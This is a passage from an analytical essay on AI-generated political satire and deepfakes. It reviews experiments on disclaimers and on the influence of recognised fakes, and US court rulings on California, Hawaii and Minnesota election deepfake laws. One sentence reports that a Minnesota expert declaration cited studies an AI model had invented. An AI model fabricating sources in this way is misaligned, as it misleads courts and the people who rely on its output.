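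Each explanation is probably right about some clips, and the two can reinforce each other. In the odds example, stranger politics weakens the evidence from absurdity, while better AI removes the evidence from visible fakery. Both may have affected the Vance spoof. If politics were the main cause, misreading of written satire should have risen since 2019 by about as much as misreading of video. None of the studies above asked the same questions in different years, so they can't show whether this happened.

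### The missing experiment

Searches for this topic found no experiment that keeps a joke the same and varies only how realistic it looks. Barari's skit presented a fake scandal, and Groh's speeches were serious. Studies of deepfake parodies have focused more on the effects of disclaimers.

The experiment would not be hard to run. A comedian could perform, say, twenty short jokes as a politician, half of them mild and half wildly absurd. The researchers would then make several versions of each performance:

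- the comedian in a wig, visibly not the politician
- the same performance with the politician's face and voice added by AI, but with noticeable flaws
- the same again without flaws
- a written transcript

All the videos would use the same performance, so the comic timing would not vary, which deals with Groh's worry about comic cues. Participants would see the clips without a title or account name, mixed into a feed with real political videos. Some of the real videos should be strange, so that researchers can tell whether people are recognizing satire or just doubting everything. Such doubt is a real risk. In *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), a study of 100 people, exposure to realistic AI videos disrupted confidence in authentic ones.

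As in a survey of written satire, participants would say whether they believed a clip before judging what its maker intended. A question about AI would come last, so that it doesn't put people on guard. Suppose, as an invented but reasonable example, that removing the flaws raises belief from 30% to 45% for mild jokes and from 5% to 10% for absurd ones. If each person judged one clip, about 470 people in each of the four groups would give an 80% chance of detecting that realism matters more for mild jokes. Using many jokes is just as important, since the cloned voices made a clear difference to only a few of Groh's speeches.

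A study could show people the same satire as a realistic AI video, a performance by a comedian in a wig, and a written transcript. The comparison with the transcript would matter most for regulation. If the AI video fools more people than the comedian does, but no more than the transcript, AI has only removed an advantage that video satire had over written satire. If the AI video fools more people than the transcript, viewers are trusting the picture itself, and lawmakers would have a reason to treat a realistic video differently from an Onion article.

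## What disclaimers do to understanding, enjoyment and influence

Michigan, California and Hawaii responded to realistic political fakes by requiring disclaimers. Supporters expect the notices to stop people from misreading satire, while satirists and the judge who struck down California's law think they ruin the joke. Both could be right, because most viewers who need a notice are not the ones whose enjoyment it spoils.

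### Parodies with and without a notice

*I know it's a deepfake* (Lu and Yuan, 2024) comes closest to testing this dispute. In two experiments, 2,808 people in the United States watched deepfake parodies in which politicians took opposing positions on climate change, and some saw an AI disclaimer before the video. According to the abstract, the disclaimer "significantly influenced" how well people understood the video and whether they recognized it as parody. The abstract doesn't give the direction or size of the effect, so we can't tell from it whether the disclaimer helped. The effect could also be small, because if each experiment had about 1,400 people split evenly, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation would be statistically significant.

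Understanding the parody and recognizing it as one were both linked to how much people enjoyed it, how much they dismissed it as not serious, and how much they mentally argued against it. These reactions were related in different ways to support for climate policy and willingness to share the video. But the researchers randomized only the disclaimer, so these links are correlations. People who find a clip funny, for example, may watch it more closely and therefore understand it better.

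The disclaimer was also about AI, so it could help people recognize the parody only indirectly.

### "AI-made" and "satire" answer different questions

If Musk's post of the Harris video had been labeled only "AI-generated," viewers could have reached at least three conclusions consistent with the label. They could have thought that a comedian had cloned Harris's voice, that an opponent was trying to frame her, or that her own campaign had used a synthetic narrator to save money.

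| Notice | What it tells the viewer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | How someone made the clip | Whether the events happened, and whether anybody is joking |
| Michigan's required wording | That the person did not say or do this | Whether the maker is joking or lying |
| "Satire" | That the maker is joking | Which parts, if any, are real footage |
| AB 2839's required wording | That someone manipulated the item as satire or parody | Which parts are real footage |

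Michigan's notice states that a video "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur", as quoted in LLRX's *Election misinformation & AI disclaimer wording* (2024). This wording should do more than "AI-generated" to keep viewers from taking the video literally, but it applies to both malicious fakes and comedy sketches.

A disclaimer's wording also affects how people judge the maker. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels on images, reviews earlier research in which people correctly connected "AI Generated" with AI content but thought that "Deepfake" or "Manipulated" content was intentionally misleading. AB 2839's notice put "manipulated", which suggests deceit, next to "satire or parody", which implies there is none. Searches found no test of how viewers read that combination.

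*When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) argues that it matters whether AI materially changes the "communicative status" of content, not merely whether someone used it. A real speech with AI captions is still a real speech, but a cloned voice reading invented lines is not. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that creators of political AI content in India mostly wanted to persuade people rather than deceive them, and often made their use of AI obvious to lower their legal and reputational risks. An AI notice on their videos does not indicate whether the content is meant to be humorous.

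AI notices help viewers recognize synthetic media. Karpinska-Krakowiak and Eisend (2024), in *Realistic Portrayals of Untrue Information*, found that viewers recognized deepfaked advertisements as synthetic only when a clear disclaimer accompanied them. Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, showed labelled videos of real and fake statements by Joe Biden to 204 people, who afterwards correctly recalled 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the real videos. People who disliked Biden did better, perhaps because they examined his statements more critically.

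A vague warning helps viewers much less. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Andrew Lewis and colleagues warned people that a set of five videos contained a deepfake and asked them to pick it out. Only 21.6% succeeded, according to PsyPost, when guessing would have given 20%.

AI labels can also make people worse at judging what is true. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang had 433 people rate science posts with and without an AI label. The label made true posts less credible and false ones more credible. Participants read text on a simulated Chinese platform, so the result may not apply to video or to other countries. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*, Lin has suggested adding a second disclaimer to the AI notice because readers learn too little from "AI-generated" alone.

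The best evidence for humour labels is still two studies by Ohio State's Garrett and Poulsen, published in 2019. People were more likely to see a Facebook post as false when a label identified it as humour than when it carried a warning from fact-checkers or other users, according to Ohio State University's *Garrett and Poulsen Publish "Flagging Facebook Falsehoods"* (2019). Garrett suspected that the humour label worked because it explained that somebody was joking, whereas "false" alone leaves people wondering why anyone would make the claim.

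That explanation suggests that a satire label on a realistic video would do more than an AI label, but searches found no experiment that compared them. Researchers could give the same parody an AI label, a satire label, both or neither. If Garrett is right, the satire label should reduce literal belief even among viewers who don't realize the video is AI-generated.

Some makers of fake news have put small satire badges at the bottom of their pages as cover, according to *Identifying Nuances in Fake News vs. Satire* (2019). Labelling some items can also make the others look more reliable. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews research on this "implied truth effect", which persisted even when researchers explained how the labelling worked. So if a platform labelled half the satire in a feed, people might mistake the other half for news more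 often than if it had labelled none.

### Does a notice spoil the joke?

The Onion objects that a notice takes away the surprise. To test this, researchers would show people the same joke with a notice before it, after it or not at all, and ask how funny it was. Lu and Yuan put their notice before the video, where it should spoil the joke most, but they link enjoyment to understanding the parody and don't report a direct effect of the notice on enjoyment.

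*Beauty Is Human* (2026) cites evidence that people rate an artwork lower when they learn, after a first impression, that AI made it. According to the research reviewed in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence*, people also rate art and poetry lower when they believe a machine produced it, although they can hardly tell which works a machine did produce. Unlike the loss of surprise that The Onion describes, this effect comes from people's dislike of AI work, so it could affect a comic video even if the notice appeared after the punchline. An AI notice might therefore spoil the surprise and lose the satirist some goodwill, while a satire notice would only spoil the surprise.

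People trusted candidates less when their advertisements disclosed the use of AI, according to a study by New York University's Center on Tech Policy reported by LLRX. Candidates need trust more than comedians do, but a satirist making a serious point would presumably also lose some by disclosing it.

A notice may also help some people enjoy a joke they would otherwise have missed. In an invented example, 80% of viewers get a joke and rate it 5 out of 7, while the other 20% miss it and rate it 2, for an average of 4.4. If a notice lowers the first group's rating to 4.7 and raises the second group's to 4, the average rises to 4.56, although most viewers enjoy the joke slightly less. The same notice would lower the average among regular fans, nearly all of whom get the joke without it.

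So how much a disclaimer harms satire depends on the audience and the joke. Kohls put "PARODY" in the title of his Harris video though no law required it, and evidently did not think the word would ruin the video. The Babylon Bee's "100% real" Newsom ad is a harder case, because a notice would give away the joke. Labels could also reduce satirists' reach, since people in the Ohio State study shared labelled stories less.

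### When the warning comes from other viewers

Viewers often learn that a clip is fake from the comments below it. Wack and Prochaska (2026), in *Making Sense of AI-Generated Disinformation*, tested the effect of such comments on 7,000 people in Kenya. Participants watched a generated clip in which presidential candidates discussed their part in an invented corruption scheme, with comments that varied in skepticism. When the comments did not mention that the video was synthetic, support for the politician fell. Skeptical comments restored some of that support, but not all.

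People were quicker to dismiss a deepfake of a candidate they supported than one of an opponent. Comments may therefore help least with people who already think badly of the target, even though they need the comments most.

The clip was not satire, and a comment that says "this is fake" serves the same purpose as an AI notice. A comment that says "this is a parody account" might do more. But comments are an unreliable safeguard, because a popular post can attract thousands of them and a repost usually leaves them behind. Earlier evidence is also less encouraging. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* tested short corrections from other users on false claims shown to 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. The corrections slightly reduced belief in the claims among participants in Brazil and India, often not by a statistically significant amount, and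 had even less effect in the United Kingdom. This does not contradict the Kenyan result, which concerns support for a politician rather than belief in a claim.

### Influence after people know a video is fake

A perfect disclaimer would solve the problem if recognizing a clip as fake removed its influence. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether it does in three experiments with 673 people in total. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute video in which John Carter, a fictional local official, appeared to admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess that someone had seen her eating meat.

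Some participants read beforehand that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others got a general warning that deepfakes exist, or no warning. In each American experiment, a control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words. The table gives the share of people who thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| What participants saw | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
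|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | Not tested | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning | Not tested | 62.5% | Not tested |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 53.3% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Incriminating words covered by noise | 12.0% | 10.4% | Not tested |

The specific warning helped, but about half of those who read it still relied on the video. Some may not have believed the warning, so the researchers also looked separately at people who accepted that the video was fake. In the first experiment, 53.8% of them still judged Carter guilty because of what he appeared to say in it.

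General warnings did not make people more likely to think the video was a deepfake, but they made people less sure of Carter's guilt, even when the video of his confession was real. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings because they could make people distrust genuine footage. Even the specific warning failed to persuade some people by itself. Those who thought the video was fake more often pointed to something in the picture, such as a visual defect, than to the warning they had read.

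These results are harder to interpret because Carter is fictional. Participants knew nothing else about him, and some may have treated the confession as part of a story in which he was meant to be guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky cannot rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested such confusion. Viewers know much more about a real politician, so a fake they have seen through should sway them less.

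Carter's confession also wasn't funny. Clark and Lewandowsky made new videos partly because most earlier studies had used a satirical deepfake, and they doubted that people respond to satire and serious fakes in the same way. For the same reason, their findings may not apply to satire. A satirical script usually contains lines that give viewers a reason to disbelieve it, but the confession was written to sound plausible.

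Hameleers and three colleagues studied deepfakes of real politicians in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). They surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week in 2021. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi appearing to sympathize with the people who had stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one showed the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma appearing to give an extreme speech against immigration. Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that participants found both clips much less believable than genuine videos, yet thought worse of the politicians afterwards.

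The damage was greatest among people who had liked the politician, probably because opponents' ratings had little room to fall. Fact-checks shown right after the video made people believe it even less but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Media literacy warnings did almost nothing. The clips did not change wider political views, and Americans did not become more sympathetic to the Capitol riot. Seeing the video twice deepened the damage among Americans, but the damage had largely faded in both countries by the end of the week.

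Whether corrections can repair a reputation is still disputed. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025) reports experimental evidence that journalists' fact-checks reduce the harmful effects of deepfakes.

The Austrian experiment on Ursula von der Leyen, by Weikmann and colleagues, had similar results to the Hameleers study. Its false message was that she mainly welcomed Christian refugees. On seven-point scales, people who saw the deepfake agreed more strongly that she wanted to give Christian refugees preference than people who saw the authentic video did (4.01 against 3.47), and they rated her integrity lower (3.54 against 4.06). A crudely edited video and a genuine clip with a misleading caption did not significantly lower her ratings.

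These averages don't prove that a fake influences the people who see through it. Suppose a quarter of viewers believed the von der Leyen deepfake and each rated her two points lower, while everyone else saw through it and didn't change their rating. The average would fall by half a point, almost exactly the observed drop. The same could be true of the Pelosi and Buma results. Weikmann and colleagues found that credibility did not explain the false belief about refugees, which counts against this explanation for the belief but not necessarily for the ratings. Clark and Lewandowsky's separate analysis of people who accepted that the video was fake is better evidence that a fake can influence people who see through it, though those groups were small, with between 30 and 52 people each.

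When people in the brain-activity experiment *Deepfake smiles matter less* thought that faces were AI-generated, they responded less to smiling faces but about the same to angry ones. If that holds for video, a disclaimer would weaken a flattering fake more than a mocking one. The experiment used faces without words or jokes, so this is only a guess about satire.

### Is influence through a recognized joke a harm?

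Recognized fakes can also move people towards the truth. Lu, in *Fighting fake news with fake faces*, showed 1,346 people either a real video of Trump on another subject or one of three deepfakes in which he retracted his false claims about wind energy. One deepfake was serious, one satirical and one humorous without hostility. All three reduced false beliefs, although nearly 80% of participants recognized the video as a fake, according to Scherer, in *Funny deepfake videos can reduce misinformation beliefs*. None changed support for policy. Among Trump's supporters, the humorous deepfake worked better than the satirical one, apparently because viewers mentally argued against the two to different degrees.

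These viewers may have had good reason to change their minds. A person who knows that Trump never made the speech can still learn from it that a claim about wind turbines is wrong, because the correction does not depend on who delivers it. But Carter's confession would be evidence of a bribe only if Carter had made it, so a viewer who knows it is fake should ignore it.

If a satirical sketch exaggerates a politician's real habit of dodging questions, and viewers think less of the politician because they now notice the habit, the sketch has made an argument that they can check against the politician's record. If viewers know the sketch is a joke but come away falsely believing that the politician once took a bribe, that is a harm even if they laughed. A survey that asks only whether people like the politician less doesn't distinguish between these cases.

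People who know that a message comes from AI are often still persuaded by it, whether it is text or video. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. The messages moved their views by almost 10 points, whether they were labeled as written by an AI model, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that most participants believed the labels. An argument can be good whoever wrote it, so few people would call this a failure of disclosure.

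Human impersonators also influence audiences. In *The Bitter Laughter*, a 2016 study, 182 people watched the comedian Guzzanti play the Italian politician Tremonti in either a plain imitation or one of two kinds of parody. One kind of parody left viewers with more contempt than the imitation did. The other amused them and led them to rate the character as more competent.

It is therefore hard to treat influence alone as the harm without also condemning ordinary political comedy. A stronger objection is that a cloned face and voice might leave a more lasting impression than an impersonator's performance, as Farid suggested about the Harris video. None of these experiments compares the two when viewers recognize both as satire. The proposed experiment comparing a comedian in a wig with an AI copy could test this if it also measured viewers' opinions of the politician. If both versions lowered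 those opinions equally among people who got the joke, the clone would have no extra influence on them.

A clip's influence on an election also depends on when people see it. In the Hameleers study, a single deepfake did little damage after a week. A satirical clip seen four months before an election, when AB 2839 began to apply, would probably lose its effect by polling day unless people kept seeing it, but one that spread on the last weekend could still influence voters.

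## American law and the reasonable viewer

Long before AI, American courts had to decide how to treat satire that people misunderstood, usually because someone it mocked had sued. They settled on a reasonable-person standard, under which the person mocked generally loses if a reasonable reader would not take the piece as stating facts, even when some real readers believed it. Lawmakers who wrote election deepfake laws in the 2020s used the same standard for a different purpose, with poor results.

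### The older rule

In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), Jerry Falwell sued over the mock liqueur ad for both libel and emotional distress. The jury rejected the libel claim because nobody could reasonably have understood the ad as describing actual facts about him, but awarded him $200,000 for the distress. All eight Supreme Court justices who took part voted to overturn the award. The Court held that a public figure cannot recover for distress caused by such a publication unless it contains a false statement of fact made with "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that "outrageousness" was too subjective a standard because jurors could use it to punish views they disliked.

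For public figures, this ruling largely defeats the argument that a fake harms its target even when viewers recognize it as fake. The harm may be real, but it isn't enough to make the satirist liable. The ad also had a small parody notice at the foot of the page, though the justices did not base their decision on it.

Later cases dealt with satire that did mislead people. In 1999 a Texas judge ordered a 13-year-old boy into detention over a violent Halloween story he had written for school. The Dallas Observer responded with an invented news report in which the same judge and the local district attorney jailed a six-year-old girl for her book report on *Where the Wild Things Are*. The article was not labeled as satire, some readers believed it, and the two officials sued for defamation. In *New Times v. Isaacks* (2004), the Texas Supreme Court ruled for the paper. It reasoned that some readers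 will inevitably misread satire, so what matters is whether a reasonable reader could mistake it for fact. That reader has ordinary intelligence and would notice clues such as an invented quote in which the district attorney considers trying the girl as an adult but concedes that "even in Texas there are some limits".

Both California and the satirists cited *Farah v. Esquire* (2013). Joseph Farah had published a book questioning whether Barack Obama was born in the United States. Esquire's politics blog falsely announced that Farah was withdrawing the book and pulping the copies. People contacted him to ask whether it was true, and within about 90 minutes Esquire added a note saying the story was satire. The federal appeals court in Washington still ruled against Farah, reasoning that the blog's readers would know the magazine mocked such theories and would see how implausible the story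 was.

The rule tolerates these mistakes partly because a publisher can predict how a sensible reader will react but not how every reader will. If one confused person were enough for liability, publishers could safely print only what the least attentive reader would understand. The Texas court added a second protection. Satirists always know that their pieces are literally false, so all of them would meet the usual definition of actual malice. The court instead considered whether the publisher knew, or recklessly ignored, that readers could reasonably take the piece as fact. A satirist who misjudges the audience in good faith therefore has a defense even if the joke would fool a reasonable person.

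In both cases, the courts assumed a reader who takes in the whole piece and knows something about where it appeared. That describes a regular reader of Esquire's blog fairly well, but it is a poor description of someone who sees a reposted clip with no title. A court could adjust for that by asking how a reasonable viewer would understand the repost.

The reasonable-reader rule can do little to prevent an arrest, as the case of Anthony Novak shows. He was jailed over a Facebook page that imitated his local police department's. In 2019 a federal appeals court let his lawsuit go ahead and wrote that the law does not use a "most gullible person on Facebook" standard. In 2022 the same court ended the suit because it found that officers could reasonably have believed that some of his conduct was unprotected. Novak had copied the department's warning about his fake page onto the page itself and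 deleted comments that called it fake. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023 without expressing a view on whether the page was protected parody. The decisions left the reasonable-reader rule intact.

### The ruling on AB 2839

Judge John A. Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California decided *Kohls v. Bonta* on 29 August 2025. Both sides accepted that AB 2839 had to survive at least strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that a restriction on speech serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The law singled out speech about elections, and it punished fakes likely to hurt a candidate but not flattering ones.

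Mendez agreed that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and gave the fake Biden robocall as an example of the danger. But he ruled against the law because he thought the state had less restrictive options. People can already sue over some harmful fakes under defamation, privacy and copyright law. California could also have written a narrower statute, such as one covering only false claims about when, where and how to vote, or one allowing only candidates who had suffered actual harm to sue. AB 2839 let anyone who received a covered video sue, even if the person they were suing had only reposted it.

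He also thought California had not shown that counter-speech would fail. The state's expert argued that political deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counteract. The satirists' expert answered that X's Community Notes and the AI model Grok were already flagging misinformation on a large scale. California had the burden of proof, so it lost on this point.

Mendez agreed with the satirists that the lettering on the compulsory notice was too large. The Campaign Legal Center had pointed to a 40 percent cap as a possible compromise, but he cited an appeals court decision against a warning that would have covered 20 percent of an advertisement. California asked him to remove the size requirement and keep the rest. He refused because the remaining rule would have required labels from satirists but not from people who made fakes to deceive. His reasoning leaves more room for a small notice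 on every realistic political fake, whether or not it is a joke, but he also held that any notice the state compels on this kind of speech faces strict scrutiny.

Finally, he found the law too vague, because whether a fake harms a candidate's chances depends on who sees it. His example was a satirical AI video of a candidate calling for open borders, a message that might please her supporters and put off other voters. When he asked the state's lawyer at the hearing whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video, the lawyer took no position.

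Mendez's order protects only Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert from enforcement of the law. His reasoning, that the law is unconstitutional in every application, would still help anyone else California tried to sue. California didn't appeal, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026).

### The ruling on AB 2655 and the appeal

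AB 2655 put duties on platforms with at least a million California users instead of on satirists. The platforms had to let residents report deceptive election content, answer each report within 36 hours, and remove or label covered items within 72 hours. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reports that the state defended the law by arguing that the deepfakes it covered were lies the First Amendment does not protect.

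In August 2025, Judge Mendez ruled that California's AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally stops states from holding platforms liable as publishers of what their users post. He reasoned that removing and labeling content are things publishers do, so a state cannot punish platforms for failing to do them. The ruling blocked the law for X and Rumble, a video platform. California then agreed not to enforce it against any other service that Section 230 covers, and the satirists in the case agreed that Mendez need not rule on their free speech claims. The case therefore produced no ruling on whether audiences recognize satire.

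California appealed in September 2025 and in January 2026 asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reinstate the law, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The challengers filed their answers in March. Cahill (2026), the law firm representing X, counted eleven supporting briefs from outside groups. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, listed no decision on its case page as of August 2026. If the Ninth Circuit sets aside Mendez's ruling, California's promise not to enforce the law ends and the free speech claims come back.

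AB 2655 exempted satire and parody completely but did not define them. Alliance Defending Freedom argues that the exemption would not protect its clients. A reviewer at Rumble would have 36 hours to decide whether a clip was satire, and the platform would face lawsuits for leaving up too much but no penalty for removing too much. As evidence that outsiders misjudge satire, the satirists cite a Babylon Bee article headlined "Ninth Circuit Court Overturns Death of Ruth Bader Ginsburg". The fact-checking site Snopes consulted 15 sources before finding that the story had no basis in fact, and later relabelled it as satire. This suggests that a hurried reviewer might doubt his own judgment that a clip is satire, though it doesn't prove that Snopes believed the story.

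Section 230 also protects users, so somebody who reposts another person's video is usually not liable as its publisher, though this protection does not cover a caption they write themselves. In the Dallas Observer and Esquire cases, the people who wrote the satire also controlled the setting in which readers first saw it. On social media, the person who removes the title is often not the satirist and is rarely liable for defamation.

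### Hawaii's satirists argue that people believe them

Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii blocked Act 191 on 30 January 2026, three days before it was due to apply again for the election season, in *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The act covered digitally made election advertising that showed people saying or doing things they had not, if it would lead a reasonable viewer to believe that they had. Distributors broke the law if they recklessly disregarded the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people voted. People could avoid liability by including a disclaimer that the events did not occur, in letters at least as large as any other text. If the fake altered existing material, the disclaimer also had to cite the original.

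Nobody had prosecuted The Babylon Bee or Dawn O'Brien, so they first had to show that the act arguably covered what they planned to post. The Bee told the court that people had mistaken its articles for real news, that fact-checkers had examined them, and that some of its invented headlines had later come true. Hawaii's lawyers replied that satire that describes itself as satire cannot, by definition, convince a reasonable viewer. In a defamation case, the two sides' arguments would have been reversed, and the Bee would have argued that no sensible person could believe its articles.

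Park accepted the satirists' argument, but her reasons are weak evidence about reasonable viewers. The misread articles show that some actual readers were mistaken, which the Texas court had said does not settle the matter. They were also written, while Act 191 was chiefly about images, audio and video. Park also found that O'Brien's AI images of Governor Green would easily qualify because they looked remarkably like him. One of O'Brien's planned images shows Green holding a sign that reads "Satire and parody require labels". A viewer could find the face perfect and still doubt that a governor would pose with that sign. Park needed only an arguable reading of the act to let the case proceed, so these passages matter less as findings about audiences than they might seem.

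On the merits, Park reasoned much as Mendez had. Hawaii had a compelling interest, but it had not shown that counter-speech, public education and existing laws would be inadequate. The act was also extremely broad. The state's lawyer conceded that it covered a private message seen by only one person. Park barred the state from enforcing the act at all, whereas Mendez's order protected only the people who had sued.

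### Parody that would fool a reasonable person

AB 2839, AB 2655 and Act 191 all covered only media that a reasonable person would take for real, so obvious parody needed neither an exemption nor a label. A special rule for parody could matter only if the parody would fool a reasonable person, and the laws treated such parody very differently.

| Rule | Obvious parody | Parody that would fool a reasonable person |
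|---|---|---|
| Defamation of a public figure, after *Isaacks* | Protected | The target can win if it states a damaging falsehood and the publisher knew or ignored that readers could take it as fact |
| AB 2839 | Not covered | Illegal before an election without the satire notice, if likely to harm a candidate |
| AB 2655 | Not covered | Exempt, if the platform recognizes it as parody |
| Act 191 | Not covered | Illegal in election season without a notice that the events did not occur |

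O'Brien's planned image of Trump endorsing Green is an example of this kind of parody. Her good faith would count in her favour under the defamation rule but not under AB 2839, because that law defined malice as knowing that the content was false, and every satirist knows this. Hawaii's standard was no better for her, since she openly hoped her posts would persuade people not to vote for Green. Both states kept the language of recklessness but dropped the protection for satirists who honestly expect the audience to get the joke.

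A rough calculation shows why a cautious satirist in California would have labelled even obvious parody. Suppose the satirist sees a 5% chance that a judge will decide a video could fool a reasonable person, and that losing would cost $100,000. The expected cost is $5,000 per video, plus legal fees in the cases the satirist wins. Adding a notice is free, though it spoils the joke. Mendez likewise wrote that any maker of AI satire would feel compelled to include it.

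His explanation of why AB 2839 covered these particular satirists is harder to defend. He wrote that the law applied because ordinary people had mistaken their videos for authentic ones. Courts in the older cases refused to infer what a reasonable person would think from the mistakes people actually made. He also adopted the satirists' broad reading of the law, under which a realistic voice could be enough to make a clip seem authentic. That reading helped them here because it made the law easier to strike down. Satirists would lose much of their protection if a judge in a defamation case reasoned the same way.

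### What the judges knew about audiences

Neither judge cited a survey or experiment on how often people take satire literally. The expert evidence was about political deepfakes in general. Alvarez, the witness whose declaration California relied on, also gave evidence for Hawaii. The satirists' expert in both states was Christopher Lucas, a co-author of the experiment with the invented Elizabeth Warren scandal. He told Park that the usual complaints about deepfakes, that they are convincing, memorable and quick to spread, apply equally to written misinformation. His testimony agrees with his experiment's findings and weakens the case for a law aimed only at digital media, but it does not show whether viewers understand jokes.

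Both experts thought that better media literacy would help people judge political deepfakes. Alvarez had reservations about the cost, and Park replied by citing a Supreme Court precedent that a state may not "sacrifice speech for efficiency". The experiments are less encouraging, at least about quick measures. Media literacy warnings had almost no effect in the study of the Pelosi and Buma deepfakes, though a short warning is not the same as years of teaching.

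Because of the burden of proof, the satirists could win without showing that audiences understand them. In their Ninth Circuit brief, they stress that California has not identified a single voter anywhere whom the targeted content deceived. Yet the Bee told the court in Hawaii that people had mistaken its articles for news, and Mendez had found that ordinary people took the satirists' videos for real. The statements are technically compatible, because the brief is about what California proved, but a judge who read all three would have good reason to think that satire fools some people.

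American courts do use audience surveys in one kind of parody case, trademark disputes. These cases depend on whether ordinary consumers are likely to be confused about who makes a product, and companies often commission surveys to show this. In *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023), the whiskey company sued the maker of Bad Spaniels, a dog toy shaped like its bottle. In the company's survey, 29% of respondents thought Jack Daniel's had made or approved the toy. The Supreme Court ruled that the usual confusion test applied because the toymaker was using the joke as its own brand, but added that a parody's mockery makes confusion less likely. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in a concurrence that courts should be careful with surveys about parody, since some respondents may misunderstand the law or not get the joke.

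Her caution would apply to political satire too. Still, a judge should reach a different view of what a reasonable person would think if a survey found that 60% of viewers believed an unlabelled video than if it found that 3% did. The reasonable viewer doesn't have to match the average one, but if that viewer recognizes satire that most people miss, the standard starts to look like a fiction that protects satirists for reasons other than clarity. Some such reasons are good, such as the value of mocking the powerful, but courts would do better to state them openly.

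### Minnesota and the other states

In September 2024 Kohls and Mary Franson, a Minnesota state legislator, sued over the state's law against political deepfakes. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute describes the law as a ban on AI parody of candidates. The federal judge read it more narrowly, as covering only fakes realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe. In January 2025 she refused to block it, partly because Kohls labels his videos as parody and so had not shown that the law applied to him. She found that Franson had waited too long to sue.

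Kohls thus lost in Minnesota because a judge thought that a reasonable person would understand his work, and won in California after a judge concluded that ordinary people had not understood it. The laws differ in other ways, but the contrast shows that the phrase "reasonable person" does little by itself to decide a case. The evidence about audiences was even weaker in Minnesota, where the judge threw out a declaration by one of the state's deepfake experts because it cited studies that an AI model had invented. X filed its own challenge to the Minnesota law in April 2025.

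There are no federal rules on AI in elections, so campaigns have to work with older rules written for other problems. Shapanka, in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, sees no consensus emerging among the states. A satirist whose video crosses state lines can therefore face a notice requirement in one state, a criminal ban in another, and no special rule in a third.

### The Talarico ads

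In 2026, AI-made ads attacked James Talarico, a Democrat running for the US Senate in Texas. In one, his likeness read aloud old posts that he had written. Viewers could correctly believe that he wrote the words but also wrongly believe that he read them on camera. The laws described above don't distinguish between these beliefs.

Defamation law would give Talarico little help if the ad quoted him accurately. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a case about allegedly fabricated quotations, the Supreme Court held that changing a speaker's words does not make a quotation false for defamation purposes unless it materially changes the meaning. A cloned voice reading his exact words does not obviously change their meaning. The answer could be different if an ad like this added remarks of its own, such as having the likeness call a post one of his favourites. Even a pleased tone of voice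 might make a politician appear to endorse today something he wrote years ago.

AB 2839 would probably have covered the ad if it had run in California, because the ad shows a candidate doing something he did not do and was meant to hurt him. But the required notices would not describe it well. Hawaii's law would require a notice that the ad "depicts appearance, speech, or conduct that did not occur". That is true of the performance, but some viewers would conclude that Talarico never wrote the posts, a false belief that would help him. A notice such as "AI voice reading real posts" would be more accurate, but none of these laws offered that wording.

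Since 2019, Texas has made it a crime to create a deepfake video and publish it within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. The law defines a deepfake as a video, made with intent to deceive, that appears to show a real person doing something that did not happen. Talarico did not read the posts on camera, so the ad meets the second part of the definition, but its maker could argue that there was no intent to deceive because the words were genuine. The law would not cover an ad released more than 30 days before the election, regardless of intent.

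It is less clear whether the ad is satire. Making politicians recite their own embarrassing words is an old comic technique, and if an impersonator had read the posts on a late-night show, most people would call it satire. But satire isn't meant to be taken literally, and this ad works only if viewers believe that Talarico wrote the posts. It also lacks the absurd lines that let viewers recognize the Harris video as fake, because none of its words are made up. It is probably best described as an attack ad that quotes Talarico accurately but falsely shows him reciting the posts.

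A sensible viewer could easily take the recording for real, so the reasonable-person standard gives a clear answer here. But that mistake matters only if it changes what the viewer thinks Talarico believes. Researchers could test this by showing some people the ad and others the same posts as text with their original dates, then asking both groups when he said these things and whether he still holds those views.

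## European law and evidently satirical works

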